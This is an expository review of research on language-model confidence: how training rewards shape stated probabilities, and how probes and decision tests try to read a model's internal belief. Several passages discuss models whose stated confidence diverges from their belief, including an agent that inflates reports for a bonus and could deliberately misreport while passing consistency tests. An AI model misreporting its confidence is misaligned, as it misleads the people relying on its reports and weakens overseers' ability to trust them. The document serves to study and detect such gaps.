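An automatic check usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A wrong answer therefore gets 0 whether the model states it with certainty or calls it a guess, and so does "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.1, so training favors guessing over admitting ignorance. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, citing Kalai and colleagues, note that most benchmarks score answers the same way.

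This explains why models guess, but not why they would overstate their confidence. When the reward doesn't depend on the stated probability, saying 100% earns no more than saying 30%, so Paul would gain nothing by exaggerating.

Damani and colleagues nevertheless found that this kind of training changed the model's stated confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. After training, they asked it for its answer and its confidence. They also trained a second version using RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), in which the reward scored the model's confidence.

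| | Accuracy on HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on six other tests | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, the model got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37. On the other tests it got 46% wrong, and both scores were 0.46. A model with the same error rates that said 100% every time would have the same scores, along with an AUROC of 0.50. Calibration improved on HotpotQA only because the model answered more questions correctly. On the other tests, where its accuracy barely changed, calibration got worse.

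No reward in this training depended on stated confidence, so the rise looks like a by-product. Damani and colleagues observe that the model typically commits to an answer while reasoning, which inflates its token probabilities. If this commitment also made the model treat the answer as certain, the model would be more like Ines than Paul.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) explain the rise in token probabilities mathematically. If the reward depends only on correctness, a model can get the highest possible average reward by putting all its probability on one correct response, and it gains nothing by keeping some on alternatives. It may then concentrate its probability just as heavily on one response to similar questions that it gets wrong.

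Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on math problems with a right-or-wrong reward, and its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They measured overconfidence as the part of the ECE where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.31 to 0.36 for token probabilities but fell from 0.43 to 0.36 for stated confidence, presumably because the model became more accurate. But the AUROC of stated confidence also fell, from 0.61 to 0.53, which made it almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

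Models trained to forecast can also be overconfident. Sarfati and colleagues studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which its developers trained from Qwen3-8B with a related method. The model was overconfident at each of ten settings for the randomness of its output.

### Adding a score for confidence

RLCR adds a Brier score to the reward for a correct answer. A model that states a probability *r* gets 1 − (1 − *r*)² if it is right and −*r*² if it is wrong. A wrong answer stated with 100% confidence gets −1, while one stated with 30% confidence gets −0.09.

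If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, the best report is *p*, and the expected reward is then

p − p(1 − p) = p²

When a reward combines correctness with the Brier score, the expected reward is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer and accurately stating the chance that it is right. The correctness term is needed because, with the Brier score alone, the model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0%.

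The logarithmic score is also proper, but it doesn't work as a simple replacement. Suppose the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. Its expected reward for correctness is 0.3, but even an honest report has an expected logarithmic penalty of about 0.61, for a total of −0.31. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, for a total of zero.

RLCR reduced the ECE on HotpotQA to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other tests, the ECE was 0.21, which was much lower than after right-or-wrong training but still high. Most of the improvement came from the reward itself. Prompting the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to reason about its uncertainty reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even when told not to do this reasoning.

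The RLCR model was also asked the same question many times. Only one answer can be right, so its confidence in the different answers should add up to no more than 100%. The total was close to 100% on HotpotQA but often above 100% on other tests. When it exceeded 100%, either the model's beliefs were inconsistent or the probabilities it stated didn't match them.

The available evidence doesn't show how RLCR improved the stated probabilities. The model may have begun to report information about its errors that its activations already contained, or it may have learned to judge its answers better. The training did more than lower every stated probability by the same amount, because AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.69 on HotpotQA, and a uniform reduction would have left it unchanged.

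### Separate rewards for answers and confidence

Ma and colleagues found that RLCR could leave a model less accurate than ordinary right-or-wrong training. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult math competition, Qwen3-8B got 32.8% right after RLCR and 40.0% after ordinary training. Damani and colleagues found almost no difference in their math experiment, with 72.7% after RLCR and 72.9% after ordinary training, so the effect may depend on the model and the difficulty of the problems.

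The proposed cause is a conflict between the two parts of the reward. Training for accuracy also raises a model's confidence if its confident answers tend to be right, but the Brier term pushes confidence down if the model is already overconfident. When one reward applies to the whole response, these changes partly cancel.

Ma and colleagues' alternative, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), has the model write its reasoning and answer first, then its confidence. A reward for correctness applies only to the reasoning and answer, and a second reward applies only to the confidence. Across five sets of math problems, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. Its main advantage over RLCR was its accuracy, which matched that of ordinary training.

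DCPO's confidence reward penalizes the absolute difference between the model's stated confidence and a target. The target combines whether this attempt was right with the share of several attempts at the same question that were right. This reward isn't a proper scoring rule, although Ma and colleagues assume one in their proof that DCPO leads to accurate confidence.

Suppose 70% of a model's attempts are right and the model can't tell which. If the training target is the average of the attempt's outcome (100% if right, 0% if wrong) and the 70% success rate, it is 85% after a right attempt and 35% after a wrong one. When the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the target, the model should report 85% rather than 70%, because stating the more common target minimizes its average penalty.

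Using only the share of correct attempts would avoid this problem, but that version had an ECE of 0.209 in the experiments. A version that used only the result of each individual attempt, and so should have favored reports of 0% or 100%, had a lower ECE of 0.138. A reward that doesn't favor honest reports can therefore produce better calibration.

### Five proper scoring rules

A forecasting model can be trained with a scoring rule as its only reward. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compared five rules by training versions of the same open model, GPT-OSS-120B, that differed only in the scoring rule. They used 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events for training and 965 others for testing. For each question, the model read news summaries from before a cutoff date, reasoned, and gave a probability, which the rule scored against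 what happened later.

All five rules give the best expected score to a forecaster who reports her belief, but they penalize departures from that belief differently. Suppose one forecaster believes 5% and says 15%, while another believes 45% and says 55%. Under the Brier score, both lose the same amount of expected score. Under the logarithmic score, the first loses about two and a half times as much as the second. The Beta(8,8) rule gives most of its weight to probabilities near 50%, so the first loses only about a three-hundredth as much as the second.

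| Training reward | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.110 | 0.186 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic | 0.043 | 0.165 | 0.741 |
| Beta(2,8), weighted toward low probabilities | 0.045 | 0.168 | 0.737 |
| Spherical | 0.054 | 0.168 | 0.735 |
| Brier | 0.057 | 0.165 | 0.751 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.095 | 0.173 | 0.737 |

Every rule improved the model, but Beta(8,8) hardly reduced its calibration error. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, so good forecasts often had to be low, and Beta(8,8) rewards a model little for correcting errors in low forecasts. Training with a rule may therefore do little to encourage honest forecasts, even if honesty earns the best expected score.

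Most of this comparison uses a single training run per rule, so chance could account for some of the differences. Turtel and colleagues ran the logarithmic and Brier versions with three random seeds each, but didn't repeat the Beta(8,8) run. The ECEs were 0.031, 0.034 and 0.063 for the logarithmic runs and 0.059, 0.065 and 0.073 for the Brier runs. The logarithmic score still had a lower average ECE, but the ranges overlap, and the Brier score's advantage in AUROC disappeared.

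Turtel and colleagues also estimated how much of each improvement came from less systematic bias, less random noise and more information about the outcomes. Less bias contributed the most under both the logarithmic and Brier rewards, lowering the untrained model's Brier score by about 6%. More information lowered it by 3.7% under the Brier reward and 1.3% under the logarithmic reward.

A model could reduce its bias by stating lower numbers without changing its beliefs. A gain in information is harder to explain that way, because lowering every number by a fixed rule wouldn't improve how the forecasts rank events. But the model could have already had that information and only started to report it, so these estimates don't show whether its beliefs improved.

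### Comparing forecasts within a group

The incentive depends on the training method as well as the scoring rule. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which most of these experiments use, the model makes several attempts at each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Subtracting the average is harmless. It lowers the rewards of all attempts at a question by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same. Ye and colleagues prove that, on average, it leaves the direction of the training update unchanged and only makes the update slightly smaller (seven eighths as large with eight attempts).

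Standard GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's rewards, and this can change which report is best. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model's forecasts vary slightly around 70%. Under the Brier score, a small increase in the forecast raises the reward in proportion to 0.3 if the event happens and lowers it in proportion to 0.7 if it doesn't. The expected gain and loss balance, because 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.3 × 0.7.

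All attempts at a question share the same outcome, so the spread of their rewards is also proportional to 0.3 if the event happens and to 0.7 if it doesn't. Dividing by the spread therefore makes the upward and downward pushes equally strong. Since the event happens 70% of the time, upward pushes are more common, and they continue to outweigh the downward ones as the forecasts rise toward 100%. The division turns the Brier score into something like the absolute penalty, which also favors a report of 100%.

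Ye and colleagues give a general formula for the distorted target. For a question with several possible outcomes, let *q*ₖ be the probability of outcome *k* that the evidence supports, and σₖ the spread of the rewards when *k* happens. With a very large group, training pushes the forecast toward

q̃ₖ ∝ qₖ / (σₖ + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the example, this gives a target of about 84% at first, and the target rises as the forecasts do. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten a forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another.

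To test this, Ye and colleagues trained ALPHABET, their news-searching forecaster, with and without dividing by the spread, using either the Brier score or the logarithmic score as the reward. With either reward, the division made the forecasts progressively worse by both scores, mainly because they became too extreme. The share of questions on which the model gave the right outcome the highest probability didn't change significantly. Turtel and colleagues left out the division for the same reason.

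This is one of the clearest cases where training changed the probabilities a model states but not which outcome it favors. Its beliefs may still have changed, because training could have made it more certain of the outcomes it already favored.

ALPHABET's best version, which omits the division, improved its Brier score (summed over all outcomes) from 0.731 to 0.626 on 230 later events. It was trained on forecasts from several dates before each event. A version trained on one date per event reached only 0.668, and the difference was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

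Better searching accounted for only a small part of the gain. Articles found by the trained model improved various models' forecasts by 0.011 to 0.016, while training improved forecasts by about 0.06 when the articles stayed the same, as described earlier.

Rewarding only the best forecast in each group would distort the incentive even more directly, by recreating the contest for a single prize. Suppose a model believes an event has a 70% chance of happening, and its eight forecasts range from 60% to 80%. The highest forecast wins if the event happens and the lowest wins if it doesn't, so a forecast of 70% never wins. A forecast of 100% would win whenever the event happened, so training would favor it even though each forecast was scored with a proper scoring rule.

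None of the reinforcement-learning experiments described here rewards only the winner, but Halawi and colleagues came close in how they selected fine-tuning examples. When an event happened, any forecast higher than the crowd's beat it, however extreme, so they needed the 15-point limit.

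## How can a model's internal belief be measured?

To tell whether training has changed a model's belief or only its report, we need a measure of belief other than the stated probability. A private bet would measure Paul's belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) doubt that bets or scoring rules would work on a language model, because it can't receive the payment and may not care about money. They suggest looking inside the model, since researchers can read and alter its activations and can ask each question without the model remembering the last one. Researchers could instead infer a belief from many of the model's answers and decisions taken together.

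### Probes trained on labeled examples

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained such probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France", each labeled true or false. They ran every sentence through the model and recorded the activations at its last token, where the model can draw on the whole sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, this gives a list of 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers. After subtracting the average list from each sentence's list to get *h*, they chose the weights *w* that made the following formula fit the labels best:

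probability of being true = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

A total *w·h* of 0 gives a 50% probability that the sentence is true, and 2.2 gives 90%. The weights define a "truth direction", and the farther a sentence's activations lie along it, the higher the probability the probe assigns. The researchers kept 30% of the sentences out of training to test the probe.

To measure a model's confidence in its own answers, researchers label those answers right or wrong. This can take little data. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) computes its direction as an average displacement over fifty labeled examples, without fitting any weights. The resulting score can rank answers, but turning it into a probability takes a further step.

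A probe trained on labels of right and wrong answers can show a reporting gap where none exists. Suppose a model, like Ines, believes and states 90% for a class of answers that are right 70% of the time. The probe will learn that the activations for these answers go with a right answer 70% of the time, so it will output 70%. This is 20 points below the stated probability, even though the model stated exactly what it believes. A labeled probe estimates the probability supported by the information in the activations, which may be closer to *p* than to *q*.

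Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, similarly object that labels bring in outside information, which makes it harder to interpret a probe's output as the model's own belief. So when a probe is well calibrated but the model states an overconfident number, as in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, the difference is weak evidence that the model is misreporting its belief.

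### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

Take the question "Are cats mammals?" The researchers give it to the model twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the activations each time. The two versions differ in their last word as well as in their truth. To keep the probe from simply detecting the word, the researchers subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". They then train a linear probe to give each version a probability of being true, choosing the weights that minimize the sum of two losses:

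consistency loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

confidence loss = [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

If the probe gives 90% to "Yes" and 30% to "No", the probabilities add up to 120%, so the consistency loss is 0.04. The confidence loss is 0.09. Without the confidence loss, the probe could reach zero loss by giving 50% to every answer. The final estimate is the average of p(yes) and 1 − p(no), which is 80% here.

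This method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over five models and ten sets of questions. The models' own outputs, adjusted so that each answer came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time. The losses don't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues tried both and kept the higher accuracy.

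One of their tests created something like a reporting gap. They put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, which led the model UnifiedQA to imitate the mistakes. The model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations still contained the information needed for the right answer when the model gave the wrong one.

The method is less suitable for measuring degrees of belief. A probe that gives 70% to "Yes" and 30% to "No" is perfectly consistent but has a confidence loss of 0.09, while one that gives 100% and 0% has no loss. Training therefore pushes the estimates toward certainty, whatever the model's confidence.

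A more basic objection is that the losses don't distinguish truth from other features, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For any feature that divides questions into two groups, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters, a probe has a total loss of zero if it gives 100% to "Yes" and 0% to "No" for one group and the reverse for the other. Whether training finds truth or some other feature depends on which is most prominent in the activations.

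In one experiment, researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. Probes that had classified the reviews as positive or negative then did no better than chance, and many sorted the prompts by the random word instead. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. The probes predicted Alice's opinion, and their predictions depended little on the review.

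If a user's opinion is prominent in the prompt, a probe may pick up what the audience expects, and researchers may mistake this for what the model believes. A model that shaded its answer toward the user's opinion would then seem to have no reporting gap. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found that much of the variation in the method's performance comes from data that don't isolate a single feature, and it offers a way to measure how well a dataset isolates one.

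### When does a representation count as a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

To meet the accuracy standard, a probe's readings should mostly be true on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. If the probe gives probabilities, they should do well under a proper scoring rule. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading much of the internet. Because a sincere but mistaken belief like Ines's fails the accuracy test, researchers have to establish that a probe works on settled questions before using it to look for mistaken beliefs elsewhere.

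Accuracy on settled questions doesn't show that a probe measures belief, because other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth on those questions. Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that were more than 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but accuracy fell to 40–60% when they added sentences containing "not".

Coherence tests are meant to catch such failures. A probe that gives 80% to "Paris is in France" should give 20% to "Paris is not in France", and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning shouldn't change the result. Researchers can check coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 100%. However, Farquhar and colleagues proved that many features other than belief are also coherent.

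Uniformity requires that one method of reading beliefs work across subjects. Researchers need this to apply a method developed on capitals and sums, where they have labels, to forecasts, where they don't. The evidence is discouraging. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on simple sentences about cities was almost perfect on similar sentences from the fourth layer of Llama-3.1-8B onward. But between the fourth and tenth layers, it got negated versions of these sentences almost perfectly backward. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

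Even at later layers, probes transferred poorly to harder tasks. On statements about how many of five cities are in a given country, a probe trained on such statements had an AUROC of 0.82, while one trained on the two-city version had an AUROC of 0.57, barely better than guessing. The activations contained the information, but along a different direction. Asking "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact also rotated the truth direction by almost 90 degrees. A probe trained on bare statements may therefore poorly measure what a model believes when someone asks for its opinion.

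The last standard, use, addresses the objection that a probe may find information the model never uses. A doctor could diagnose an illness from a patient's blood sample even if the patient doesn't believe he is ill. Similarly, activations may contain enough information to work out an answer even if the model's later computation never uses that information. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing this by intervention. If researchers push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward "false", a model that uses this representation might stop recommending an umbrella in the rain.

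*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested an intervention of this kind on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 1,024 factual questions. Most of the directions found for particular kinds of truth made the model more truthful when added, but the direction common to all of them made it less truthful. The directions therefore affect behavior, but the one that best meets the uniformity standard didn't have the effect we would want from a belief.

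The effect to expect isn't always obvious. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker. If we lowered Paul's belief from 70% to 60%, he might still tell his clients 90%, and only his bets would change. So a representation can affect a model's decisions without affecting the probability the model states.

### Inferring a belief from many answers

Smolin and Wilder ask whether a single number can explain a model's behavior, without examining its activations. They gave nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, a model judges from a patient's profile whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads a game of Werewolf, where players try to identify opponents with secret roles, and judges whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the third, it predicts which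 of two versions of a social science experiment had the higher average result.

For each case, the researchers asked the model for 16 outputs in separate conversations. Three were about probability: a number, a choice among five ranges, and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One simply asked, for example, whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 combined four probability thresholds with three ways of presenting them. For a 20% threshold, the model might be told to screen if the probability of disease is at least 20%, asked whether to take a bet that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not, or told to treat a missed case as four times as bad as a needless test. Someone who maximizes expected value would give the same answer to all three.

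The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each case has one hidden number *z*, the degree of belief. The stated probability varies from one response to the next but has an average of *z*. The chance of a "yes" decision rises with *z*:

log odds of "yes" = α + β × (log odds of z), with β > 0

Each decision prompt has its own α and β. The model is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no" (log odds of zero) when *z* is at a threshold that depends on −α/β. If that threshold is 20% and β is 2, the model answers "yes" about 16% of the time when *z* is 10% and about 75% of the time when *z* is 30%. A larger β makes the probability of "yes" rise more steeply around the threshold.

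After fitting these parameters on some of the cases, Smolin and Wilder tested them on others. They estimated *z* from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the strongest models, the predictions ranked 80–95% of pairs of cases correctly and explained 60–90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions, so one number per case seems to capture most of what the answers have in common.

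The predictions for strong models also remained accurate when the researchers fitted the parameters on two domains and tested them on the third, and when they did the same with the three ways of presenting a decision. If a model merely followed a separate pattern for each kind of prompt, these predictions would probably be inaccurate.

To measure how much of this they could have learned just by asking for a probability, they predicted each of the other 15 outputs twice, first from the stated probability alone and then from all the remaining outputs, and compared how far each prediction beat chance. For example, if all the remaining outputs put 90% of pairs in the right order and the stated probability alone puts 87% in order, the stated probability accounts for 37 of the 40 points above chance (50%), or 92.5%. This share was over 90% in the best models and much lower in weak ones.

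A model's belief can also change as it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. A probe reading from one run may therefore differ from the probability stated in another, even when the model states what it believes in both.

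### The scale of the inferred belief

The 90% figure measures only ranking, so a language model that added ten points to every probability it stated would score just as well. Comparing the stated probabilities with *z* wouldn't reveal the inflation either. The statistical model assumes that the two are equal on average, so any inflation common to all the reports becomes part of the estimated "belief".

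The researchers can sometimes detect the inflation from the decision thresholds. Suppose a model must screen every patient whose probability of disease is at least 20%. The table shows the threshold that the researchers would estimate on the scale of *z*.

| What the model does | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|
| States its belief and decides by it | 20% |
| States ten points more than it believes, but decides by its belief | 30% |
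| States ten points more than it believes, and decides by the inflated number | 20% |
| States its belief, but waits for 30% because it is cautious | 30% |

So a raised threshold may come from inflation or caution, and a correct threshold doesn't rule out inflation. Comparing the three ways of presenting a decision helps a little in telling inflation from caution. Inflated reports should raise the threshold however the choice is presented, while a dislike of gambling should raise it only for bets. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the choice was a bet. Of the three models Smolin and Wilder show in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra had the thresholds closest to the instructed ones.

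This is some evidence that the strongest model's decisions and stated probabilities use the same scale. But every prompt told the model to give its reasoning before answering. A model could write down an inflated probability while reasoning and then compare that number with the threshold, as in the third row of the table. Paul's private bet was informative because his clients weren't watching, whereas a decision that a model writes after reasoning in text may be subject to the same trained habits as its stated probabilities.

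### Do decisions reveal more than the stated probability?

Yamin and colleagues test stated probabilities without assuming particular preferences for the model. If a stated probability is the belief behind a model's decisions, it should meet two conditions. First, it should contain all the model's information about the outcome, so an observer who already has the probability can't predict the outcome any better by also learning the decision. Second, as the probability rises, the model's choices should shift toward actions that are better when the event happens.

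The agent from the earlier example states 80% whenever it believes anything between 60% and 80%, to earn a bonus. If it acts only when it believes at least 70%, then among the cases where it says 80%, the event will happen more often when it acts than when it doesn't. It therefore fails the first condition, because its decisions give information about its belief that its stated probability doesn't.

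The researchers tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. In separate conversations, each model stated the probability of a medical condition and chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition, but to different degrees. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 5–6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Only one combination clearly violated the second condition.

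A model can fail these tests without misreporting. If its stated probability varies randomly around its belief, a decision from another conversation gives an observer a second reading of that belief and so improves the prediction. The tests can also miss a gap between belief and report. A model that always adds ten points to its belief passes both, because an observer could subtract them without losing any information. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport and still pass.

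The researchers also told the models that their stated probabilities would be scored by squared error. GPT-5's and DeepSeek-R1's answers changed about as much as when the researchers repeated the original question, while Llama's changed considerably more. However, the experiment only told the models about the score and did not reward them based on it.

### Models that bet against their stated confidence

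Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) got less favorable results in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They asked seven models 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and measured confidence by the stated probability and by the token probabilities of a one-letter answer. In a separate conversation, they showed the model a market probability and required it to bet up to $100 on one side. A model that believes "yes" is 60% likely should bet on "yes" if the market probability is 45%. No model bet consistently with its confidence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT-4o models often bet against theirs in a majority of cases.

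Most of the models understood the task. When asked to bet on whether a fair coin would land heads, all except Gemma 2 9B always chose the right side. Risk aversion can't explain the result either, because it should make a forecaster bet less without changing sides. Nor can learning from the market, because a forecaster who averages her 60% with the market's 45% still ends up above 45%, so she should bet on the same side.

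In a second experiment, models that were unsure of an answer could use a search tool, which they were told was reliable. Most used it somewhat more when their confidence was low, but for some combinations of model and measure, search use was almost unrelated to confidence. In a third, the researchers told models that their answers were wrong. GPT-4o defended its confident answers more consistently than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Across all the experiments, calibration correlated only weakly with consistent behavior, at 0.17 on average.

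The contrast with Smolin and Wilder arises partly because the studies define consistency differently. Pal and colleagues take the stated probability literally and compare it with the market's. In their main analysis, Smolin and Wilder estimate a separate threshold for every decision, so a model that takes a bet only at 40% or higher, when the bet is worth taking at 20%, still counts as predictable. Risk also contributes to the contrast, because Smolin and Wilder's models could decline a bet and Pal and colleagues' could not.

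The studies also tested different models. Pal and colleagues used older ones, such as Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, and Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models were less coherent. But model strength doesn't fully explain the differences in coherence, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models.

Framing can change the probability a model states, and reasoning can affect whether its decision matches that probability. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, asked six small models for a probability, then presented the same evidence with the penalty for each kind of mistake. Adding the penalties moved the stated probabilities by 16 to 24 points, after allowing for random variation. When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability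 they had stated in the same reply. When they reasoned first, three of the more capable models made contradictory decisions only 5–8% of the time.

Pal and colleagues suggest two explanations for their result: their measures of confidence may miss the belief that a model acts on, or the model may have no fixed belief. They found that each model's bets agreed about 90% of the time across two versions of the task with different attitudes to risk. This could be because a stable belief, different from the stated one, guides the bets. But both versions showed the model the same market odds, and the published sample prompt for these questions includes a worked example of a bet on "yes". A habit of copying the example could produce the same agreement without any underlying belief.

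## How far do stated probabilities differ from what probes read?

A probe on a model's activations often answers more questions correctly than the model does, which can make it seem that the model knows things it doesn't say. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested that interpretation on two early open models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They used yes-or-no search queries (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and true-or-false claims (CREAK). For each question, they compared the answer the model gave a higher probability with the answer a linear probe rated more likely. For GPT-J, the probe was barely more accurate than the model on BoolQ (62.5% against 61.8%), somewhat more accurate on SciQ (88.6% against 84.1%) and much more accurate on CREAK (71.0% against 50.4%).

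If the models were hiding knowledge, the probe should be confidently right on many questions where the model is confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues call these cases "deception", in quotation marks because they don't claim that the models intend anything. Such cases were common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. The models' answers on CREAK were no better than guesses, and the researchers thought a better prompt would probably change the result.

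In most other disagreements, either the model or the probe was unsure. A probe can gain accuracy on such questions with little information about the answers. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 90% when the evidence is almost even, and a well-calibrated probe gives it 45%. The probe's answer is then "no", which is right 55% of the time. The model also did better than the probe on some questions, so averaging their probabilities beat the probe alone in four of the six combinations of model and dataset.

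The comparison was also uneven, because the probe was trained on many labeled examples and the model was not. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, the model scored 6.9 percentage points higher than the probe on SciQ and 4.0 higher on CREAK, but 1.7 lower on BoolQ. In a talk on *Cognitive Dissonance*, Casper attributed the probe's usual advantage to this difference in training, not to hidden knowledge.

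### An overconfident forecaster

Sarfati and colleagues compared probes with stated probabilities for forecasts, mainly using Eternis-Forecaster 8B, the overconfident forecaster described earlier. They used short-answer questions about news events from the OpenForesight dataset. For example, the model had to predict where a rapper charged with a terror offence would have his first court hearing (the correct answer was Westminster Magistrates' Court). Most prompts included five news articles. The model reasoned, gave an answer and stated the probability that the answer was right.

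The dataset comes from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025), which proposes training forecasters with a reward that combines accuracy and a version of the Brier score. The published sample prompts also tell the model that a Brier score will determine its reward, so in principle it has a reason to state the probability it believes.

Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a model's answer would be right. The probe uses a summary of how the activations in layer 21 of the model's 36 layers vary together over the prompt and the reasoning. On 302 new questions, with ten attempts at each, the probe had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. The stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 50% but too high above it. Answers with a stated probability of about 93% were right 70% of the time,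 and those at about 75% were right 44% of the time.

The researchers repeated the comparison with two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, which they didn't train to forecast.

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

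The GLM models sometimes wrote a draft answer or a probability while reasoning, which a probe could have picked up. After the researchers removed these cases, the probe's AUROC for GLM-4.5-Air was still 0.11 higher than that of the stated probability. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the difference shrank to 0.055, which is within the margin of error, so the evidence for that model only firmly supports the improvement in calibration.

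### Would rescaling the stated probabilities do as well?

Someone who knew the forecaster's record could correct its stated probabilities without using a probe, by reading "93%" as 70% and "75%" as 44%. This correction improves calibration without changing the AUROC. The probe for Eternis-Forecaster 8B ranked answers no better than the stated probabilities did (0.756 against 0.758), so rescaling the stated probabilities might close most of the gap between 0.093 and 0.044. Sarfati and colleagues didn't report rescaled forecasts.

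They conclude that the model's overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". Their result for this model fits the opposite conclusion just as well, because a model like Ines, with beliefs in the right order but too high, would produce the same numbers if it stated its beliefs exactly.

The probe and the stated probability could have equal AUROCs and still contain different information, because they could rank different pairs of answers correctly. One could check whether they do by using the test that Yamin and colleagues applied to decisions, with the probe's reading in place of the decision.

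Rescaling can't explain the result for GLM-4.5-Air, because the probe also had a higher AUROC (0.783, against 0.691 for the stated probability). The activations must contain information about which answers are right that the stated probability leaves out. Part of the loss could come from stating only a few round numbers. If a model gives 85% for half of its answers, the stated probability can't rank those answers against each other, but a probe can.

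*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* makes the comparison that is missing for the forecasts. The researchers used questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA to fit an order-preserving correction to Qwen3-14B's stated confidence and to train a probe. They then applied both, unchanged, to three other sets of factual questions. They also tested the probe on a set of math problems, MATH-500. The table gives each method's ECE.

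| Questions | Model's accuracy | Stated | Stated, after rescaling | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| Three other factual sets (average) | 26% | 0.542 | 0.274 | 0.056 |
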